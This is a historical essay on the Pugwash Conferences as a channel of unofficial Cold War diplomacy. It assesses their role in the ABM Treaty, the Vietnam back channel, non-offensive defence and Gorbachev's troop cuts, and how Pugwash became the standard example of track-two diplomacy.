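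The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is a confidential American record of the discussion. Doty told the Soviet participants that each side made cautious guesses about what the other was building and often overreacted. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, said this was already happening, as the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads in response to Soviet missile defences. Ruina pointed out that such missiles could do more damage than those with single warheads, so the other side might take them for first-strike weapons. A missile defence could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it never intercepted a missile.

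The US government's recent decision to build a missile defence weakened the Americans' position. Ruina explained that the system would be thin, able to stop a small Chinese attack but useless against a Soviet one. Artsimovich replied that his side made no distinction between thin and thick systems. Shchukin said that a defence too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb. He defended anti-ballistic missiles as perfectly moral and denied that they were responsible for improvements in offensive missiles. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, agreed that designers would go on improving offensive missiles anyway, but conceded that defences could affect how many a country built.

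Millionshchikov recalled hearing Ruina call for a ban on missile defences in 1964. He said the Soviet side had opposed the proposal and had not even thought it necessary to analyse it. Banning defences while leaving offensive missiles alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves", because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. He was glad that his American colleagues had since changed their views and were willing to discuss offence and defence together. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, also found the American position very different from what he had heard at Udaipur.

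This doesn't sound like a man the Americans had converted three years earlier. He may have been choosing his words for the generals behind him. Their presence made the meeting a promising route to the Soviet leadership, but it also made it harder for him to admit a change of mind. His position had certainly shifted somewhat, because one of his agenda items was how to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin. The Americans had shifted too. Wiesner's discussion paper set out four possibilities: an unrestricted arms race, a ban on defences with a freeze on offensive weapons, a ban on defences with cuts in offensive weapons, and limits on both. Khvostov wanted to concentrate on the last. The agreements of 1972 took roughly that form, so the scientists' exchanges look more like a negotiation than like one side teaching the other.

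At the end of 1967 Millionshchikov, the most important Soviet scientist in this account, told the Americans that he was not yet prepared to make their case to his leaders. If he recommended any of it, he said, a leader would question him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers. He insisted that the discussion was purely academic and that the questions were not ready to go to governments.

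### From the scientists to the treaty

The study group met in Moscow on 30 October 1969, three days after the end of a Pugwash conference at Sochi, on the Black Sea. The official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki the following month. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The United States chose to defend a missile base. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, the kind of city defence that the Udaipur paper had warned about.

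Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists made a real difference to this result. They had personal and institutional links to the few people who decided Soviet policy, and they used those links at important moments. The leadership also watched Pugwash closely. When a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about ABMs at a conference in 1967, the leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials later explained their policy, in public and in private, in terms of strategic stability. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, had given the study group lunch in December 1967. On one known occasion he argued for a policy based on deterrence at a high-level meeting on offensive forces.

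Most of this evidence concerns scientists' opportunities to influence Soviet policy. Very little evidence shows what any scientist said to Brezhnev or Kosygin about ABMs. Soviet officials could also have adopted the language of strategic stability because they knew the Americans would like it.

Kubbig goes further than Evangelista's evidence seems to allow. He credits the Americans in Pugwash and the study group with radically changing the Moscow leadership's position, although he also finds that the sources show the limits of Pugwash as a forum. In Adler's account, the decisive work took place in the United States, where American experts developed the theory of arms control and the government adopted it as the basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Pugwash could have been one route, but official diplomacy was another.

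American officials were making the same case. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson urged Kosygin to limit missile defences, but Kosygin rejected the idea of giving up a defensive weapon. McNamara set out the action-reaction argument publicly in San Francisco that September, and Doty handed out copies of the speech in Moscow. Even without Pugwash, Soviet leaders would almost certainly have heard the argument by the time the negotiations began. But the scientists had an advantage over officials because they could present it repeatedly, as a matter of Soviet interest, to colleagues who knew them and had less reason to suspect a trick.

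Another explanation is that the technology did not work. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny, who wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. It later emerged that its designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet leaders had reached a similar conclusion by 1972, they could give up a larger system with little loss and without accepting any theory about stability. It is unclear how pessimistic they were, and an American assessment can't settle the question.

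Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. This helps to explain why they were willing to negotiate, but on its own it explains the terms less well, because leaders who still expected a good defence of their cities would have been giving up a great deal. They had another reason to want limits once the Americans started building their own missile defence system. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the growth of the Soviet nuclear threat.

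The evidence for Pugwash's influence is strongest for the meetings themselves and weakens at each step towards the treaty. There is strong evidence that the meetings created trust among the scientists. At the end of the 1967 meeting, Kapitza said that neither side had felt the need to pay compliments, and that this proved they were friends. There is also fairly strong evidence that long contact changed some Soviet scientists' views, although Millionshchikov's conversion was probably slower and less complete than the Americans remembered. It is harder to say whether those scientists would have changed their minds anyway. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose ABMs by thinking for themselves and reading American publications, but they were unusually independent people.

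The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists changed the decision. Evangelista believes the leaders' technical advisers were still hopeful about missile defence, in which case the scientists' warnings may have been essential. If the advisers had already given up on it, the treaty would probably have happened anyway. The surviving evidence is not enough to show which is true. It seems likely that Pugwash made the treaty easier for the Soviet side to accept, but nobody has shown that the treaty depended on it.

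### The Vietnam channel

In the same years, Pugwash contacts also served as a back channel over the Vietnam War. At a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, Kissinger, then a consultant to the US government, discussed the war with the French biologist Herbert Marcovitch. Marcovitch went to Hanoi in July with Raymond Aubrac, a French United Nations official and friend of the North Vietnamese president, Ho Chi Minh. They met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, and reported that talks could follow if the United States stopped bombing the North.

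The Johnson administration gave the channel the code name PENNSYLVANIA. In August it sent a reply through Kissinger and the two Frenchmen, offering to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly and on the assumption that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just before the message was due. North Vietnam rejected the offer as conditional, and the exchange ended in October.

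Kissinger was still working on the problem in Moscow that December. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences record, he complained that Hanoi had said only that talks "could" follow a bombing halt. He suggested that a trusted intermediary might state his own understanding that talks would follow and infiltration would not increase, while Washington assured him privately that the halt was unconditional, so that both sides could save face. Millionshchikov replied that private intermediaries had already tried and failed, and that none could succeed until the United States showed the will to end the war. Official talks opened in Paris in May 1968, after Johnson publicly announced a partial halt to the bombing.

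## How Pugwash became the standard example of track-two diplomacy, 1973–2026

After 1972 Soviet and American officials no longer needed scientists to get them talking about arms. They had the SALT negotiations, and from 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact also held talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in central Europe. Pugwash lost much of its value as a way of passing messages. Kraft and Sachse think the treaties Pugwash had welcomed may even have weakened it, though nobody has yet studied this properly.

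The organisation still kept growing. In 1977, 223 people from 47 countries came to its twentieth-anniversary conference in Munich, and by 1987 about 2,200 scientists had been to at least one meeting. But small specialised groups now did more of the detailed work, and they could spend years on a subject that official negotiators had neglected or failed to settle.

### The specialised groups

Pugwash set up a study group on European security in 1965 in response to European complaints. *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft 2020) describes how ten to fifteen European scientists began meeting in Geneva in 1959, sometimes at the homes of two wealthy American backers. After the 1962 conferences, the West German group complained that the Americans, Soviets and British had dominated the discussions and sidelined the smaller countries. The Europeans wanted to discuss the division of Germany. The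 subject was awkward for the leadership because conference statements in 1963 and 1964 had sharply criticised the Western alliance, reviving old American suspicions about whose side Pugwash was on.

By the 1980s politicians and military officers were attending these meetings too. The 48 participants at Mragowo, Poland, in May 1987 included Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, and a colonel from the Polish General Staff. Afterwards the Executive Committee, formerly the Continuing Committee, published a long statement in Pugwash's newsletter. The committee took sole responsibility for the text and warned readers not to treat it as a consensus, which let it publish proposals without attributing them to any participant.

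The Geneva workshops on nuclear forces stayed closest to the superpowers' agenda. At the fifteenth, in June 1987, participants spent a day on the ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a new missile defence, then two days on deep cuts and "minimum deterrence", the smallest arsenal that would still deter an attack. Martin Kaplan, the secretary general, wrote that there was perhaps little more to say about the first subject, since everyone agreed that the treaty should be strictly observed. He expected Pugwash to work indefinitely on the second, and on the harder problem of getting from a minimum arsenal to zero.

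Another long series of workshops dealt with chemical weapons, alongside official negotiations in Geneva. In 1987 the Executive Committee believed the workshops had helped those negotiations "in some measure". The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. Kraft and Sachse mention chemical and biological weapons as a field in which Pugwash may have had real influence, but the two writers they cite, Kaplan and Julian Perry Robinson, were both active in Pugwash's work on the subject.

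### Armies that could only defend

The work of the group on conventional forces is better documented. In the 1980s the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, and NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop an attack. Negotiators had tried for years to agree on a balance between the two sides' forces.

Robert Neild, a Cambridge economist, came to think that military balance was the wrong goal. He told Spencer (1994) in an interview, *Robert Neild (nonoffensive defence), 1994*, that weapons cannot be measured against each other, so each side always believes the other has more. A July 1987 Los Angeles Times article, *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe*, made the same objection. It also argued that security depends less on balance than on whether armies are designed and trained to attack or to defend.

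The alternative was non-offensive defence, which means an army able to defeat an invasion but unable to mount one. Its Danish theorist Anders Boserup held that stability had little to do with parity, as Science for Peace's *The Non Offensive Defense of Europe* reports. The condition he wanted was "mutual defensive superiority". If *D* is a country's strength in defence and *O* its strength in attack, countries A and B are both safe when

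*D*(A) > *O*(B) and *D*(B) > *O*(A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side can attack with a strength of 100 and defend with a strength of 80. The sides are equal, but whichever attacks first will win. If both cut their attacking strength to 50 and keep their defences, neither can win by attacking. One side could also make its cuts alone without becoming easier to invade, provided that the weapons it gave up were of little use in defence. That condition is hard to meet because tanks serve both attack and defence, and an army usually needs some of them to retake lost ground.

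Boserup and Neild led a Pugwash working group on the idea with Albrecht von Müller of the Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, West Germany. The Executive Committee claimed in 1987 that the concept had been developed "mainly" through Pugwash workshops, but Neild told Spencer that the ideas had been "brewed up in a lot of places" and that the German researcher Horst Afheldt had been extremely important. Another German, Lutz Unterseher, founded a separate study group in 1980 and worked out force structures and costs in detail.

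### How the idea reached Moscow

Neild felt the group was getting nowhere with the Soviet side, because the people Moscow sent to Pugwash did not seem to have serious links with policy-makers. The Mragowo list gives him some support, since only two of the 48 participants came from the Soviet Union and one of them was an organic chemist. The Poles and Hungarians were keener, and Neild thought they were probably pressing the idea within the Warsaw Pact.

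The opportunity came at a large forum in Moscow in February 1987. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, one of its organisers, had first heard of non-offensive defence at a Pugwash meeting in Budapest the year before. He writes in *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament* that he invited Boserup, Neild and von Müller to speak. He had got to know Gorbachev's scientific advisers through a different organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, which a group of Soviet academicians had approached in 1983.

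Neild and Boserup arrived a day early to see Georgi Arbatov, director of the Institute of the USA and Canada in Moscow and an adviser to Gorbachev. They asked whether they should keep working through the Pugwash group. Arbatov told them to "forget about Pugwash", because for institutional reasons it was not the best way forward, and to come back with a few colleagues. In May they spent several days with Soviet specialists, including Arbatov's deputy Andrei Kokoshin and people from the party's Central Committee.

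Gorbachev had already adopted the principle of "reasonable sufficiency", under which the Soviet Union would keep no more forces than it needed. Neild guessed that the phrase was a deliberately vague compromise with the military, and one of the Soviet participants more or less confirmed it. Lev Mendelevich, head of planning at the Foreign Ministry, then suggested that the Westerners write to Gorbachev to ask what the phrase meant, and that they tell Mendelevich and Arbatov when the letter was on its way. Neild took this to mean that the two men would draft the reply and define sufficiency as covering only defence.

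The four scientists, now including von Hippel, wrote to Gorbachev on 10 October 1987 and signed as members of the Pugwash study group. They proposed cutting tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery between the Atlantic and the Urals to equal levels, well below those of whichever side had fewer. They also wanted to ban ballistic missiles in Europe with a range of more than about 50 kilometres. Gorbachev answered on 16 November that their approach was "very close to our understanding of the problem". He wrote that armed forces should be able to repel an attack but not be usable for offensive purposes. The Federation of American Scientists printed the letter and the reply in its newsletter in February 1988.

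Von Hippel remembers proposing the letter at the Pugwash conference in Austria that September. Neild, who was looking through his papers as he spoke to Spencer, mentioned a letter of August 1987 in which he had told the others of Mendelevich's idea. Neild's account therefore has some documentary support, but both men may be right, since the first suggestion may have needed repeating. If the reply was drafted as Mendelevich planned, it is better evidence of what the reformers wanted than of what Gorbachev had learned. Neild recognized this when he said that the Soviet advisers were using the Westerners to get ideas "with which to fight an internal battle".

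### Did it shape the troop cuts?

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. The remaining divisions would become "unambiguously defensive". Von Hippel thought that he and his colleagues had suggested a cut of 1,000 tanks at a workshop in Moscow the year before.

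The choice of units is the most suggestive part of the announcement, because Gorbachev could have saved money by cutting troops of any kind or bringing home the most expensive ones. He also removed assault river-crossing units, which matter mainly to an army that intends to advance. Theorists of non-offensive defence had recommended such cuts, and some of his advisers certainly knew their work. Kokoshin took an active part in Boserup's group, and in 1988 he and Major General Valentin Larionov wrote an article on conventional forces and stability. It reappeared in *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (Boserup and Neild 1990), a collection drawn mostly from the Pugwash workshop.

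Western ideas can be traced as far as Gorbachev's advisers, but not from them to Gorbachev himself. Knight (2026), in *Beyond pleasant lunches*, looked for a record of Kokoshin briefing Gorbachev and found no clear evidence of one. Knight thinks Arbatov is the likelier link. Arbatov did tell Spencer in general terms that Western ideas had been influential, but she wished he had been more specific.

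Even a complete trail would lead to sources besides Pugwash. Knight quotes a passage from Evangelista's book, based on a 1990 interview with Kokoshin, that identifies Unterseher as the Western writer who particularly influenced Kokoshin. A Soviet embassy attaché in Bonn had been inviting Unterseher to lunch since January 1987 and asking for his unpublished papers. Unterseher tells this story himself in *Pleasant Lunches* (2018), and Knight, who retells it, is his close friend, so this rival claim also comes from interested parties. Gorbachev had other sources as well. A Politburo record described by the National Security Archive shows him calling for proposals on conventional cuts that would take account of ideas from American senators and European social democrats.

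Gorbachev also had strong reasons to cut his forces that didn't depend on anyone's theory. Knight puts military spending at 15 to 25 per cent of the Soviet economy, and Gorbachev had committed himself to sufficiency in 1986, before Neild and Boserup put their case to Arbatov. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, whom Knight quotes, found that Soviet civilian experts were at first hostile to non-offensive defence and wrote favourably about it only after Gorbachev took power. The demand for cuts therefore came before Soviet experts took up the idea. Western researchers probably helped to decide what kind of forces the Soviet Union withdrew and gave the reformers arguments to use against their own generals, but they are much less likely to have caused the withdrawal. Pugwash introduced some of these people to one another and gave them somewhere to work on the idea, until a Soviet official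 advised them to bypass Pugwash.

Something similar happened with test-ban verification. In the Gorbachev years, when scientists had more places to meet than before, the Soviet Union let foreign scientists set up a seismic station near its test site at Semipalatinsk, a quarter of a century after the sealed stations of 1962. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, places this among the contacts that Soviet scientists made in addition to Pugwash.

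### The label

Nobody at the first conferences called them track-two diplomacy. Kraft and Sachse write that such exchanges came to be called "Track II" in the period they study, mainly 1955 to 1965, but the article they cite for the definition, "Foreign Policy According to Freud", appeared in the winter of 1981–82. In it, the psychiatrist William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville defined track two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction". They were interested in the psychology of conflict and in what people from hostile nations can learn about each other when they meet without instructions.

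The definition fits Pugwash only in part. A conference with circulated papers, a chosen guest list and Soviet delegates carrying twelve pages of directives was hardly unstructured, though the definition fits the walks and dinners better. But the term gave scholars a category for Pugwash, which was an obvious candidate because it was old, famous and fairly well recorded. As early as 1971, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman had expressed nearly the same idea without using the term, describing Pugwash as a channel for regular informal exchanges between scientists from East and West.

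In the 1990s Pugwash became a standard case. In a 1992 article on the spread of arms-control ideas, Adler called it a kind of "switchboard" through which experts made and kept up connections. The metaphor implies that Pugwash connected people but leaves open whether their conversations mattered. Kubbig made a bolder claim in the 1996 English version of his study of the ABM Treaty, where he called the scientists "icebreakers".

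The Nobel Peace Prize came in 1995, after two unsuccessful nominations in the 1960s. The committee honoured Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and eventually to abolish them, but it named no treaty. The prize was soon used as evidence of Pugwash's influence. Kraft and colleagues cite it, along with tributes from Kissinger and Gorbachev, as a sign that Pugwash's contributions mattered politically. The prize shows that the committee admired Pugwash, but the committee had no special access to Soviet files on its influence.

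Until Evangelista published *Unarmed Forces* in 1999, the example had lacked a book-length study of how such groups affected Soviet policy. He argued against a common view that their influence had been negligible and that the Reagan administration alone deserved credit for ending the Cold War. That view was still strong enough that the book's reviewer in Physics Today warned that anyone who credited Rotblat or Sakharov with radically changing Soviet policy risked being accused of revisionism, though the reviewer thought Evangelista had made a powerful case. More than twenty years later, Kraft and Sachse still called his the only book-length study of Pugwash in a single country. Much of what other writers say about Pugwash's influence in Moscow therefore rests on one scholar's interviews and archival work.

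### Pugwash and Dartmouth

Like Pugwash, the Dartmouth Conference was a long-running unofficial channel. Norman Cousins, the editor who later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, started it in 1960. It was named after the American college that hosted its first meeting, and it brought together prominent Soviet and American citizens, including writers, scholars, business people and former officials. It was strictly bilateral, whereas Pugwash had dozens of national groups.

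Dartmouth is at least as good an example of track-two diplomacy in general as Pugwash. Its participants were more typical of people in public life, and because it involved only two countries, it could deal directly with the problems between them. People cite Pugwash when the subject is science, mainly because its founders claimed that scientists were especially suited to the work, a claim Dartmouth did not make for its editors and bankers. Pugwash also had Einstein's name on its founding document and, later, a Nobel Prize, and it left papers that interest historians of both science and diplomacy.

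### Counting treaties

The organisation has usually described its influence by listing treaties. In 1972 Millionshchikov named six agreements that had drawn on proposals examined at Pugwash, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. For the thirtieth anniversary, in July 1987, twelve people met in the village of Pugwash and issued a similar list, which added the SALT II agreement of 1979. Rotblat and Betty Royon, Eaton's former assistant, both signed it. The group wrote that Pugwash could take pride in having contributed "in some degree" to avoiding nuclear war. British Pugwash repeated a similar list in a 2025 booklet.

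Such lists are hard to test because they rarely include details of the contribution. Discussing a treaty beforehand, suggesting one of its terms and persuading a government to sign it are very different achievements, but they all get equal credit in a list. Spencer, a long-standing member of the Canadian Pugwash Group, had good reason to accept Millionshchikov's version, but she wrote in 2007 that she knew of no independent proof for most of it. She made an exception only for the ABM Treaty, where she thought the evidence was abundant. The surviving records of the scientists' talks do not justify so strong a judgment.

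To better measure Pugwash's influence, Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction from James Voorhees, who wrote the history of the Dartmouth Conference. An organisation can influence a government's policy directly, or it can change the climate of opinion in which the government makes policy. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. The claim about opinion is more plausible but harder to disprove, since hundreds of other people were trying to change the same climate.

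Two years later Kraft and Sachse went further and proposed to stop concentrating on influence in the narrow sense. They asked whether a friendship made at a conference should count as influence, or a private remark that someone repeats to a minister. They suggested studying instead what Pugwash meant to its participants and how it brought scientists into politics. This is a sensible approach for historians, who can study both in the existing archives. It is less useful to anyone deciding whether to set up a similar channel, because a meeting can mean a great deal to its participants without affecting their governments.

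They also suggest that Pugwash's long life is a measure of its usefulness. Governments kept letting people attend, and the Soviet government kept choosing whom to send, which it would hardly have done for decades if it got nothing in return. But the return may have been publicity, or information about Western thinking. Organisations also survive because they have loyal members and find new money. In 1987 Pugwash won two cash prizes and put the money towards a three-million-dollar fund for its future.
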